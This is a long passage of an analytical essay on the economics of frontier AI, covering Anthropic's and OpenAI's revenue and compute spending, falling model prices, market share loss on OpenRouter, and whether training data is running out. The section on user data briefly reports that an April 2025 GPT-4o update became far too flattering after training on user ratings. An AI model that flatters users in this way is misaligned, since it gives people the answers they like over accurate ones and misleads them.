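Anthropic's quarterly figures suggest that high sales in one quarter led to large purchases of compute in the next. In the second quarter, revenue rose by 144 per cent and compute spending by about 66 per cent. In the third, revenue growth slowed to 47 per cent, but growth in compute spending increased to about 77 per cent. Two quarters at one company can't establish a pattern, but the type of compute Anthropic bought also suggests that it was responding to demand. About $5 billion of the third-quarter bill went on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. Anthropic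 probably wouldn't have bought so much compute at the higher price if it had planned for this demand.

It also means that $9.9 billion bought less computing power than it might have, because some of the money from the revenue surge went to higher prices for scarce chips. Spending therefore grew faster than computing power.

Over the longer run, Anthropic's compute spending has also grown much more slowly than its revenue. If current sales controlled spending, the two should have grown at about the same rate. Spending grew about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025, and nearly fivefold a year between 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 and about elevenfold a year between 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Spending therefore looks more like it follows a long-term plan, which Anthropic adjusts when sales differ from what it expected. It has to plan that way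 to some extent, because developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have.

None of this shows whether spending leads to better models. The research behind the coding agents of late 2025 took place in a year when investors paid about half of Anthropic's bills. Customers started paying for the research in 2026, and it will take longer to see what that research produces.

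### New customers or better models?

A company could cleanly separate the revenue due to better models from the revenue due to wider adoption if it stopped releasing new models and watched its sales. No company is going to do that, and the big developers don't publish revenue for each model over time.

Anthropic's serving costs suggest that its revenue growth did not come only from more people using the same models in the same way at the same prices. If it had, those costs should have grown about as fast as revenue. Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, or $225 million a month, and less than $500 million a month on serving customers in the first half of 2026. The monthly cost rose at most 2.2-fold, while monthly revenue rose about sevenfold.

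Wider adoption alone can't easily explain that. The likely causes are models that did more valuable work for the same compute, and cheaper ways of running them. Reserving scarce capacity for the customers who paid most may also have helped. The comparison has a serious weakness, because the 2025 figure comes from press reports and may include free users whom the later figure leaves out. But free use would have to account for most of the 2025 bill to remove the difference.

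Adoption also matters. R&D World attributes Anthropic's growth up to May mainly to adoption by businesses and to Claude Code, its programming agent. These explanations overlap, since many businesses adopted Claude because the agent had become good enough to be worth paying for. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so greater use had to make up for lower prices.

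Better models and new users together drove OpenAI's revenue growth. ChatGPT, followed by GPT-4, raised the company's revenue to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, more than ten times what GPT-3 had earned. Growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. The original ChatGPT was only a small technical advance. It used a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022, months before the public could chat with it. Making the model free and simple to use greatly increased demand.

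Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in early 2025, well before the surge in revenue that You and Bye link to Claude Opus 4.5. The surge is better evidence that research produces revenue, because an existing product became far more valuable when the model inside it improved.

Both surges slowed within about a year. Anthropic kept releasing better models during 2026, yet its quarterly growth fell from 144 per cent to 47 per cent and then probably lower. This suggests that an ordinary improvement brings in much less new revenue than one that makes a new kind of work possible. But growth may also have slowed because Anthropic was short of compute for part of the year and OpenAI was winning business customers. OpenAI's sales to businesses more than doubled between the start of July and late September.

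You and Bye think future growth depends on how many more such thresholds lie ahead. They suggest the next might be agents that can handle large projects, or office work well beyond programming. A company can plan its research with such a threshold in mind, but it has to sign compute contracts years before it knows when the revenue will arrive.

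## Does cheap copying speed up progress?

Developers sign large compute contracts years in advance because they expect to sell each model to many customers. A trained model is a file of numbers, which a company can copy to any number of data centres without paying to train it again. The same is true of ordinary software, but a robot maker that copies its control program for nothing must still buy or build motors, sensors and a battery for every new robot.

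Language models are somewhere in between. A running copy needs chips, so it isn't free the way another copy of a word processor is. But the same chips can serve one customer after another and load a better model when one comes out. Epoch AI notes that frontier models commonly train on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. A developer can therefore justify spending far more on training one model than anyone would spend on training one person.

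### Four times the output from twice the compute

In March 2025, Ege Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu turned this idea into a formula. They considered how much useful output a model produces, such as lines of code of a certain quality, from training compute T and inference compute I. They assumed that running twice as many copies produces twice as much output:

f(T, I) = g(T) × I

Here g(T) is the output from each unit of inference compute, which depends on how much training the model has had.

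They also assumed that a developer can trade training for inference. If it cuts training compute by a factor of x, it can keep output the same by raising inference compute by a factor of x^c:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

If c is 1, a model with a tenth of the training needs ten times as much inference to produce the same output. If c is 0.5, it needs about three times as much. Because the rule holds for any x, one can set x equal to T and then apply the first assumption:

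f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c) = g(1) × I × T^c

Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I × T^c. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2^(1+c), which is 4 if c is 1 and about 2.8 if c is 0.5. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, though with a lot of uncertainty.

Developers can usually trade training compute for inference compute only over a few orders of magnitude. Returns can still increase within this limit, because a developer that doubles both kinds of compute keeps the ratio between them constant, so the trade only has to work near that ratio. But returns can't increase forever, because a large enough developer could then produce a token with less than one arithmetic operation. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect increasing returns to last for some number of doublings, until more training no longer helps with the task.

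They also leave out the effect of extra output on prices, which matters a lot to a company that has to pay for its next model out of sales.

### Paying more for training to save on inference

Developers have two common ways to spend more on training in order to make a model cheaper to run. In overtraining, a developer builds a smaller model than the one that would give the lowest loss for its training budget, and makes up for the missing parameters by training on much more data. Training costs more than it would for a larger model with the same loss, but the smaller model is cheaper to run because it does less arithmetic for each token. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana and Frankle, 2023) extends the scaling laws to account for this saving. In distillation, a developer trains a large model and then trains a small one on its outputs. The developer pays to train both models but can serve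 most customers with the small one.

Whether this is worth doing depends on how much customers will use the model. Suppose c is 1, and a model that costs $500 million to train will cost $2 billion to run over its lifetime. The developer could get the same output in other ways:

| Training cost | Lifetime running cost | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
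| $2 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The developer minimizes total cost by spending as much on training as on running the model. If customers wanted four times as much output, the developer would spend $2 billion on each instead of $1 billion, which only doubles the total cost. A bigger market therefore justifies a bigger training run even if nobody wants a smarter model, and some of the growth in training budgets may go toward making models cheaper to run rather than more capable.

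Reasoning models make the opposite trade. The extra text they generate for each question moves costs from training to inference.

### Falling prices

If a developer produces four times as much, it will probably have to lower its price to sell it all. Let η be the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. Revenue then grows as output to the power 1 − 1/η. Combining this with Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute, which was e in the toy model of the commercial loop:

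e = (1 + c) × (1 − 1/η)

The loop accelerates only if e is at least 1. That requires η to be at least 2 if c is 1, and at least 3 if c is 0.5. If η is below 1, extra output reduces revenue.

The argument depends on how fast prices are falling and how much more customers buy as a result. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 per cent on a hard science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

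Other methods give much slower falls in price. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared the posted prices of hundreds of models with their benchmark results and found that the price per token of a given level of capability fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The estimate ranges from 29 to 59 per cent, depending on how Zhu allowed for benchmark errors. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, weighted prices by how much customers used each model and got 71 per cent.

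| What the estimate follows | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score (Roodman and Bye) | 92% |
| Price per token at a given capability, weighted by use (Zhang and colleagues) | 71% |
| Price per token at a given capability (Zhu) | about 40% |
| Average price that customers paid per token (Zhang and colleagues) | 17% |
| Price per token of models already on sale (Zhu) | 7% |

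These figures differ partly because they cover different periods and partly because most customers don't use the cheapest model that could do the job. Prices have fallen almost entirely through the release of new models, since companies rarely change the price of a model once it is on sale. Customers also spend much of the savings on better models, which is why the average price they pay has fallen by only 17 per cent a year.

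A rough estimate of η depends on the price measure. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has been growing about 4.5-fold a year. If the price of a given capability fell by 71 per cent over the same time, customers bought about 15 times as much of it, and η would be 2.2. Zhu's 40 per cent fall would make η 3.9, but Roodman and Bye's 13-fold fall would make it 1.6, which is too low for the loop to accelerate even if c is 1. All three values are probably too high, because the calculation includes customers who came because the models could do something new, not because prices fell.

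Zhang and colleagues estimated directly that a 1 per cent price cut raises the use of a typical model by only about 0.7 per cent. They doubt this estimate, because a company whose customers responded so little to price could earn more by raising it. More expensive models may also be better in ways that benchmarks don't measure, which would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. So the evidence doesn't show that demand responds to price strongly enough for cheap copying to produce accelerating revenue.

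### Long tasks and gross margins

Customers often want finished work rather than answers to benchmark questions. One reader of Roodman and Bye objected that the cost of real work includes failed attempts, checking, and the time of the person who approves the result. That cost would fall much more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score.

Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it used. After he adjusted for quality, the data didn't establish that the price had fallen. But this is weak evidence, since the token counts came from one set of measurements in summer 2026 and covered few of the cheapest models. METR's time horizons suggest that the price did fall, because they have kept lengthening even under tight limits on spending.

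Sevilla expects the shortage of compute to raise the price of the best models for customers who need long agent runs, while everyday users move to smaller models. He doesn't expect those users to end up with worse models, because small models should soon match today's best models.

Another reader suspected that prices were falling partly because investors were subsidising customers. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, helps to test this. OpenAI's was 39 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, up from 33 per cent a year earlier, according to Long Yue (2026) of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. It took in $5.7 billion and spent $3.5 billion serving customers, mostly on inference. On average, OpenAI therefore charged customers more than it spent running its models, though it may still have lost money on some of them.

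OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research that quarter, far more than that margin could cover. At 39 per cent, it would have needed about $22 billion in revenue to pay for the research. The margin also hadn't improved steadily, since the Chinese business site Huxiu puts it at 42 per cent for 2025 as a whole.

Anthropic keeps much more of each sale than OpenAI. In the first half of 2026, it had more than 80 per cent of its revenue left after paying for the compute that customers used. That figure leaves out other costs of serving customers, such as the share that cloud companies take, so it isn't a full gross margin. The gap is still large, and pricing probably explains some of it. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 60 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, according to Huxiu, and the most popular plan has cost $20 a month since February 2023. A subscriber who gives the model longer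 tasks costs OpenAI more but pays the same. Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, so longer tasks bring in more money.

### How many copies can the chips run?

The capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and Li found that it is growing much faster than raw computing power. The supply of copies is therefore growing faster than one would estimate from chip sales.

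*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses forecasts of high-bandwidth memory production to estimate that the world could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on two years' worth of new hardware, using the best current models. With the cheapest models, the upper limit would be nearly two billion, according to Stewart (2026) in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Delays in building data centres could postpone this growth.

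These numbers are huge, but they are still limits, and ordinary software has no similar limits. When chips are scarce, a developer can serve another customer only by taking compute from someone else or from its own research. Zhu found that the price of a given capability didn't fall between January and July 2026. Anthropic was rationing its customers for part of that time, so a chip shortage may be the reason, though Zhu's data can't confirm it.

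### How long a model earns money

A company can sell a model to any number of customers, but not for long. Zhang and colleagues collected weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models by changing a line of text. They counted each new version as a separate model. A frontier model's share of revenue there halved within 12 weeks of its launch period and fell by 96 per cent within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share, and the original company's later models took between a tenth and a third, depending on the method.

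The decline was fastest in programming, where a model's share halved in nine weeks, compared with seven months in role-play. Translation had no measurable decline, but this may be because new customers kept arriving for most of a model's first year.

Revenue held up much better than market share, because the market grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year. Models still on sale at the end of that year were earning about as much as they had soon after launch. The market can't keep growing that fast. If it had stayed the same size, a model whose share shrank by 7 per cent a week would have earned only about 14 weeks' worth of launch revenue over its whole life. OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily, so 14 weeks is probably too low for the industry as a whole. But developers clearly depend on rapid growth in demand to recover the cost of a training run.

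Short model lifetimes also make large training runs harder to justify. In the earlier cost example, the cheapest plan was to spend $1 billion on training. If rivals replaced the model after it had produced a quarter of the expected output, the best training budget would have been $500 million.

Developers don't lose everything they spent on a model when it becomes obsolete, because they can use what they learned to build the next one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the value of this accumulated ability falls by about 40 to 50 per cent a year, far more slowly than the value of any single model. Developers don't disclose how much of their spending goes on knowledge they can reuse and how much on models they will soon replace.

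### Imitators and open-weight models

Imitation could reduce the return on training further. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run it without paying for the training. If open-weight models quickly matched the best closed ones, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running a model, and developers could not recover the cost of training.

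Followers can usually build a comparable model for much less than the leader spent. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in compute. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could reach the same performance for a tenth of the price. Followers can reduce the cost further through distillation, which means training their model on the leader's outputs.

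The leader benefits from the same improvements, because it can use cheaper chips and better methods to train a more capable model. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to stay ahead, except on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Once a model reads handwritten digits almost perfectly, for example, there is little reason to pay for a better one. Everyday translation may be nearing that point, but programming and research seem far from it.

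Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as good at cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The gap may differ in other areas.

At the rate of decline seen on OpenRouter, a frontier model would lose about 85 per cent of its market share before an open-weight equivalent appeared, mostly to newer models from rivals. But if the market grew fast enough to keep the model's sales steady, nearly half of its first-year revenue would still be to come at that point, and the free competitor could take a good part of it.

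The evidence on prices is mixed. When DeepSeek released two open-weight models in early 2025 at about a tenth of its competitors' prices, Zhang and colleagues found that the competitors barely changed their posted prices. But in July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 per cent. Huxiu attributes the cuts partly to pressure from open-weight models such as DeepSeek's and Kimi K3. At the new price, OpenAI has to sell five times as much Luna usage to earn the same revenue.

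The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the threat from copying is smaller than it looks, because frontier developers are also making each level of performance much cheaper. This is a good reason to expect them to keep their customers, but a weaker one to expect them to keep their profits, because matching a rival's low price preserves the margin only if running costs have fallen just as far. Closed models also compete with each other on price. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, reports that mid-priced models offer 90 per cent of the capability of the best ones for a sixth of the cost.

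Anyone who downloads a model's parameters for free also needs chips to run it. About 72 per cent of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The Chinese companies that make the leading open-weight models would struggle to serve users worldwide on their own, although American cloud companies can run those models for them.

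Competition has mixed effects on the incentive to train better models. In Zhang and colleagues' market model, a rival's advance reduces what a developer would gain from a further improvement. They also find that companies invest less than would be best for society, because the benefit customers get from a better model without paying for it exceeds the profit its developer takes from rivals. But a developer that stopped improving its models would soon lose almost all of its market share, so it has a strong reason to keep training for as long as it can afford to.

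That reason would be much weaker if imitators were only six weeks behind. A frontier model would still have about two-thirds of its launch share when a free equivalent arrived, and its developer would have had very little time to recover the training cost.

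## Does growth in data still drive progress?

Leading developers and their imitators have trained on much the same text from the public web, which costs little beyond the effort of collecting and cleaning it. The third economic argument for faster progress depends on that supply. If people keep writing and models keep learning from that text, models should improve even if researchers have no new ideas.

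### A billion words

By 2001, hundreds of billions of words were online, but researchers still developed and compared most methods on a million words or fewer. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) studied the effect of using far more text. They chose the task of picking the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "to", "too" and "two". Nobody has to label training examples for this task, because well-edited text already contains the right word.

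*Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper by Banko and Brill, describes training five learning programs on up to a billion words, about a thousand times as many as anyone had used for the task before. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in data. The worst program, given 20 million words, beat the best program given one million. A trivial program that only counted neighbouring words, given 10 million words, beat all the others given one million.

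The results of this work were mixed, although people often cite it as proof that data matters more than methods. The trivial program was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, so the choice of method still mattered. Banko and Brill also looked at the mistakes one of the better programs made after training on a billion words. More data might have fixed 57 per cent of them, but another 42 per cent needed a better method because the nearby words didn't settle the question. A reply, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, found that even a billion words was too few to estimate reliably how common some words are.

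Most tasks had no free labels, so Banko and Brill estimated what it would cost to label a billion words by part of speech. A person correcting a program's labels would need about 5.5 seconds per word, or 1.5 million hours. At $10 an hour, that came to $15 million, which they considered infeasible. That sum is about 3 per cent of the cost of a frontier training run in early 2026.

Google's translation system relied on counts of word sequences, which could come from any text, so Google avoided the cost of labels. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, built models containing up to 300 billion sequences. Many valid sequences never appear even in a collection that size, and the best methods of allowing for this required a lot of computation on so much text. Brants and colleagues used a crude substitute called Stupid Backoff, which looks up a shorter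 sequence when the full one is missing and applies a fixed penalty. As the data grew, translations made with Stupid Backoff became nearly as good as those made with a better method.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) generalized from this experience, arguing that researchers should stop trying to write elegant theories of language and make use of data instead. One of their examples was a trillion-word collection that Google had released in 2006. It came from unfiltered web pages full of spelling and grammar mistakes, whereas the older Brown Corpus was tidy but had only a million words.

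Language models that counted word sequences eventually gained little from more data. In 2014, researchers built one from 975 billion tokens of web text, and it improved translation by only 0.5 to 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. Neural networks soon replaced this method but kept its main economic advantage. They learn to predict the next token, which is already in the text, so nobody has to be paid to label the data.

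### Why data became a matching cost

For a while, developers spent most of their extra compute on bigger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that this was a mistake. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The first fraction depends on the number of parameters, N, and the second on the number of training tokens, D, while 1.69 is the floor. Training compute is about

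C = 6 × N × D

so a developer with a fixed budget can have a larger model or more data, but not both. The loss is lowest when a 1 per cent increase in either would reduce it by the same amount, which happens when

0.34 × (model fraction) = 0.28 × (data fraction)

The best model size grows as C^0.45 and the best amount of data as C^0.55, where C is training compute. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens. The team's two other methods gave nearly equal growth rates for model size and data.

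DeepMind tested whether a smaller model trained on more data could outperform a larger one by training Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion), and it did better on most tests. The usual rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter comes from this model.

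In the formula, the data fraction accounts for about 55 per cent of the loss above the floor at the best split. A developer who ran out of new data could therefore remove at most the other 45 per cent, even with an infinitely large model. If data could grow too, about 50 times the compute would achieve the same reduction. Data therefore has to grow with compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, the best split requires 2.4 times as much data each year, which is close to the actual growth in datasets.

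### More text or better text?

The Chinchilla formula counts every token equally, but a model learns much more from some text than from other text. In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published an experiment on how much of the progress from 2019 to 2025 came from better data and how much from better models.

For each of those years, they chose a published model recipe (a network design and training instructions) and a public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained old recipes on new data and vice versa, with compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At one budget, they trained all 49 combinations of the seven recipes and seven datasets.

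Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They then worked out how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match the score of an older one:

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain in compute efficiency | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Better models | 3.7× | 1.24× |
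| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× |

The gain from data was therefore about 3.2 times as large as the gain from models. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect and a dataset effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, though, the gains clearly overlap. If they were fully independent, the combined gain would have been about 44-fold rather than 15-fold.

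This result reflects better selection of data rather than more of it. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, and the 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, already had about 9 billion. Models this small therefore had little use for the extra text in the much larger newer datasets. OpenWebText contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, the makers of datasets were starting from scrapes of the whole web and selecting pages with programs trained to predict which ones would improve a model.

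The experiment was also tiny. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used nearly 100 million times as much compute as the experiment's largest runs, and Patel and Han give several reasons why data selection may matter less at that scale. A small model can't hold much, so useless text takes up capacity it needs, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict selection also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the selected pages dozens of times, which works worse than training on a larger, less polished collection. Frontier developers especially need a lot of text because they train on up to 100 times as much data as Chinchilla's rule recommends, to make their models cheaper to run.

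They also think the experiment undervalues model research. Large training runs can fail in ways that small ones don't, for example when the adjustments to the network's parameters suddenly become very large. Much of the research since 2019 has gone into preventing such failures or making good use of thousands of chips. This research doesn't help models small enough to train without trouble, but the frontier models wouldn't exist without it.

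The choice of benchmarks can also affect how datasets rank. The Pile, a dataset that includes patents, legal opinions and medical papers, seemed worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han say this is because such documents don't help much with simple multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The ranking might have been different on a test of medical or legal knowledge.

Other recent experiments suggest that selection still helps somewhat larger models. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares an old and a new data recipe by training a model with 10 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of each. The new recipe gave better results on every group of benchmarks, with the largest gains in code and maths. The order of the text can also lower costs. In *Puro-2B* (2026), a project to train a small model as cheaply as possible, arranging the data in a planned order made part of the training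 1.65 times as cost-efficient. Combining this with averaging several versions of the model raised the gain to 2.4 times, so a $6,900 training run achieved what would otherwise have cost about $16,600.

Most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment were selections from the same archive of web pages. Developers can't keep making large gains by choosing more carefully from a fixed stock of text, so they eventually need new text.

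### How much text is left?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public text written by people, after adjusting for quality and for how often a model can usefully reread the text. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if developers trained models on far more text per parameter than Chinchilla's ratio. In 2022, they had first forecast that high-quality text would run out in 2026. Fortune (2024) reported that they moved the date partly because developers had learned to use the same text better, including by training on it several times.

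Bengio and colleagues give a much smaller figure, about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text on the public internet. The estimates differ thirtyfold mainly because they count different text as usable. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10 trillion tokens would be enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and 300 trillion for about 2.7 × 10^28. GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP falls between the two, so if the smaller estimate is right, the biggest models already need more high-quality text than the public internet has. The larger estimate leaves enough text for a run with 29 times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra's, which developers would reach in about two years if compute kept growing fivefold a year.

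OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* quotes Elon Musk's claim that AI developers had exhausted all human data and Ilya Sutskever's claim that the world had reached "peak data". OpenMined rejects both claims and points out that almost all of the models in question learned from the public web. Companies, hospitals and individuals hold a great deal of other text, but developers need permission to use it and usually have to pay.

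Progress in pretraining shows no sign of stalling so far in 2026. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February. Anthropic's loss has also been falling, according to figures Kaplan published in December. Raschka takes OpenAI's curve as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued and only became boring compared with reinforcement learning.

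The slow years before 2026 may have a simpler explanation than the shortage of data they suggest. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that when it fixed the problem, the gains from two years of ordinary research arrived at once. OpenAI's president described the model it finished around March 2026 in similar terms. If this is right, neither the slow period nor the sudden improvement is strong evidence about the supply of text.

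OpenAI also measured these losses on its own code. Code is the easiest type of text for developers to produce more of, because a computer can check whether it works. A model could keep getting better at predicting code long after it had stopped improving on novels or newspaper articles.

### What new data costs

Developers can buy text from its owners, but it costs far more than text collected from the web. In 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 per book for a three-year licence. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles. A typical book has about 100,000 tokens, so these payments work out at 3 to 5 cents per token. At those rates, a trillion tokens would cost $30 billion to $50 billion.

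A settlement isn't a market price, and a buyer of millions of books might get a discount. But even at a tenth of these prices, a developer couldn't afford to replace the web with licensed text. Licensing makes sense only for text that is much better than free text, or that customers specifically want a model to know.

Images and video are far more plentiful than text. Bengio and colleagues estimate that video alone could supply 10^15 to 10^16 tokens, at least 100 times as many as the high-quality text on the public internet. But one frame of video contains less meaning than a paragraph, so developers would need better methods and much more compute to train models that learn the same amount.

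*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. This method needs a different kind of data: problems for the model to attempt and a way to score the results. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning models. Good problems were therefore probably more important to the company in those years than more web pages.

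Experts write many of these problems. Mercor, a company that recruits them for AI developers, said in late 2025 that it paid them an average of more than $85 an hour. If a hard problem takes five hours to write and check, it costs about $425, and 100,000 of them cost about $43 million. Such problems cost thousands of times as much per token as web text, but the total is still less than a tenth of the cost of a frontier training run.

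A developer can also use one problem many times, because each attempt by the model produces new text that the developer can score. DeepSeek reported training R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, for about 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or roughly 5 million attempts. The attempts averaged less than about 10,000 tokens, so the model generated tens of billions of tokens in total, perhaps 1,000 times as many as the problems contained. At that ratio, paying a dollar for each human-written token would add about a tenth of a cent to the cost of each generated token, or $1,000 per million. Problems that expensive would still cost far more than the compute used to attempt them.

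Agents need more elaborate practice, which they get in what developers call environments. An environment might be a copy of an online shop or a company's accounting software, with a set of tasks and a program that checks whether the agent has completed them. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Anthropic spent nearly $19 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. If it also spent $1 billion on environments, they were a large new expense but still a small one compared with compute and infrastructure.

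### Data made by models

Synthetic data (training data produced by a model) costs little more than the compute used to generate it. A million tokens from a small model cost well under a dollar, while a million tokens of books would cost at least $30,000 at the prices above. The value of synthetic data depends on how much a model can learn from it.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) has a useful way to measure this. For ordinary training on real text, with unlimited compute, the fitted law is

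L(D) = 1.89 + 1.30 / D^0.23

By this law, halving the loss above the floor takes about 20 times as much text. The researchers value a synthetic method by measuring its loss and using the law to find how much real text ordinary training would have needed to match it. A method that cuts the loss above the floor by about 15 per cent is equivalent to doubling the dataset. The paper's own method, which builds very long synthetic documents, reached a lower loss on long pieces of code and Wikipedia articles than simply rephrasing existing text. Its gains also showed less sign of levelling off.

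Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answers. In maths, programming and formal logic, a model can propose many solutions, and the developer can keep only the correct ones. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) points out that synthetic text is less varied than human writing, and that nobody can verify its quality this way in open-ended subjects. For example, no program can pick out which generated essays about the causes of a war show the best judgement.

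Banko and Brill faced a similar limit when they chose a task for which labeled data was free. The supply of cheap data can keep growing for subjects like programming even if the supply of good human prose doesn't. Progress may then become more uneven, and faster in subjects where answers are cheap to check. Programming is one of those subjects and has also brought in much of the recent revenue, so this limit has hurt developers less than it might have.

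### Do users give the leader a lasting advantage?

A popular product also produces data, because users ask questions, correct mistakes and abandon answers that don't help. If this data improves the model, and a better model attracts more users, the leading company should keep getting further ahead. This requires that the data is useful, that rivals can't get anything equivalent, and that the benefit of more data doesn't fade too quickly.

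The last condition is a problem because, with Chinchilla's exponent for data, a company with twice as much data as its rival would have a data part of its loss only 18 per cent lower. Feedback from users may follow a different law, but if its returns diminish similarly, a rival with half as many users isn't far behind.

User data has improved some products. The makers of Cursor, a code editor, retrained their autocomplete model in 2025 on records of which suggestions people accepted. They reported that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Autocomplete suits this method unusually well, because users accept or reject a suggestion within seconds and usually know whether it is right.

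Ratings of longer answers are harder to use. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model far too flattering. The company said one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users had rewarded answers they liked, which weren't always the best ones.

Developers also can't train on all the data their users produce. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default, and these customers supply much of the models' most demanding work. Anthropic evidently considers consumer data valuable, since it changed its consumer terms in August 2025 so that it could train on chats and coding sessions unless users opted out.

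The evidence suggests that user data doesn't give a large and lasting advantage. ChatGPT has had far more users than Claude for years, yet by November 2026 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the same capability score. Frontier models on OpenRouter lose half their market share within about 12 weeks, mostly to other companies' models, which would be surprising if each leader's data kept it in front. Rivals can also get some of the benefit indirectly by training on a popular model's answers. None of this rules out a modest advantage, since Anthropic might have overtaken OpenAI sooner if OpenAI had had fewer users.

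Agents could make user data more valuable. A coding session records what someone wanted, what the agent tried, whether the program passed its tests and whether the person kept the result. That is close to a finished training task, which an AI developer would otherwise have to buy from an expert. A company with millions of such sessions would have millions of realistic problems to train on, if its customers let it use them. Anthropic was early to sell a successful coding agent, but OpenAI was winning back business customers by the autumn of 2026, despite whatever Anthropic had learned from its users.

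## How much progress comes from compute, and how much from research?

Better training data, network designs and training procedures all get more out of the same amount of computing, and researchers usually count them as algorithmic progress. A developer with enough money can buy more chips, but it has to discover better methods or copy them from someone else. A forecaster can therefore learn a lot about next year's models from next year's budgets if progress comes mainly from compute, but if it comes mainly from methods, budgets matter only to the extent that money produces discoveries.

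### Putting methods and compute on one scale

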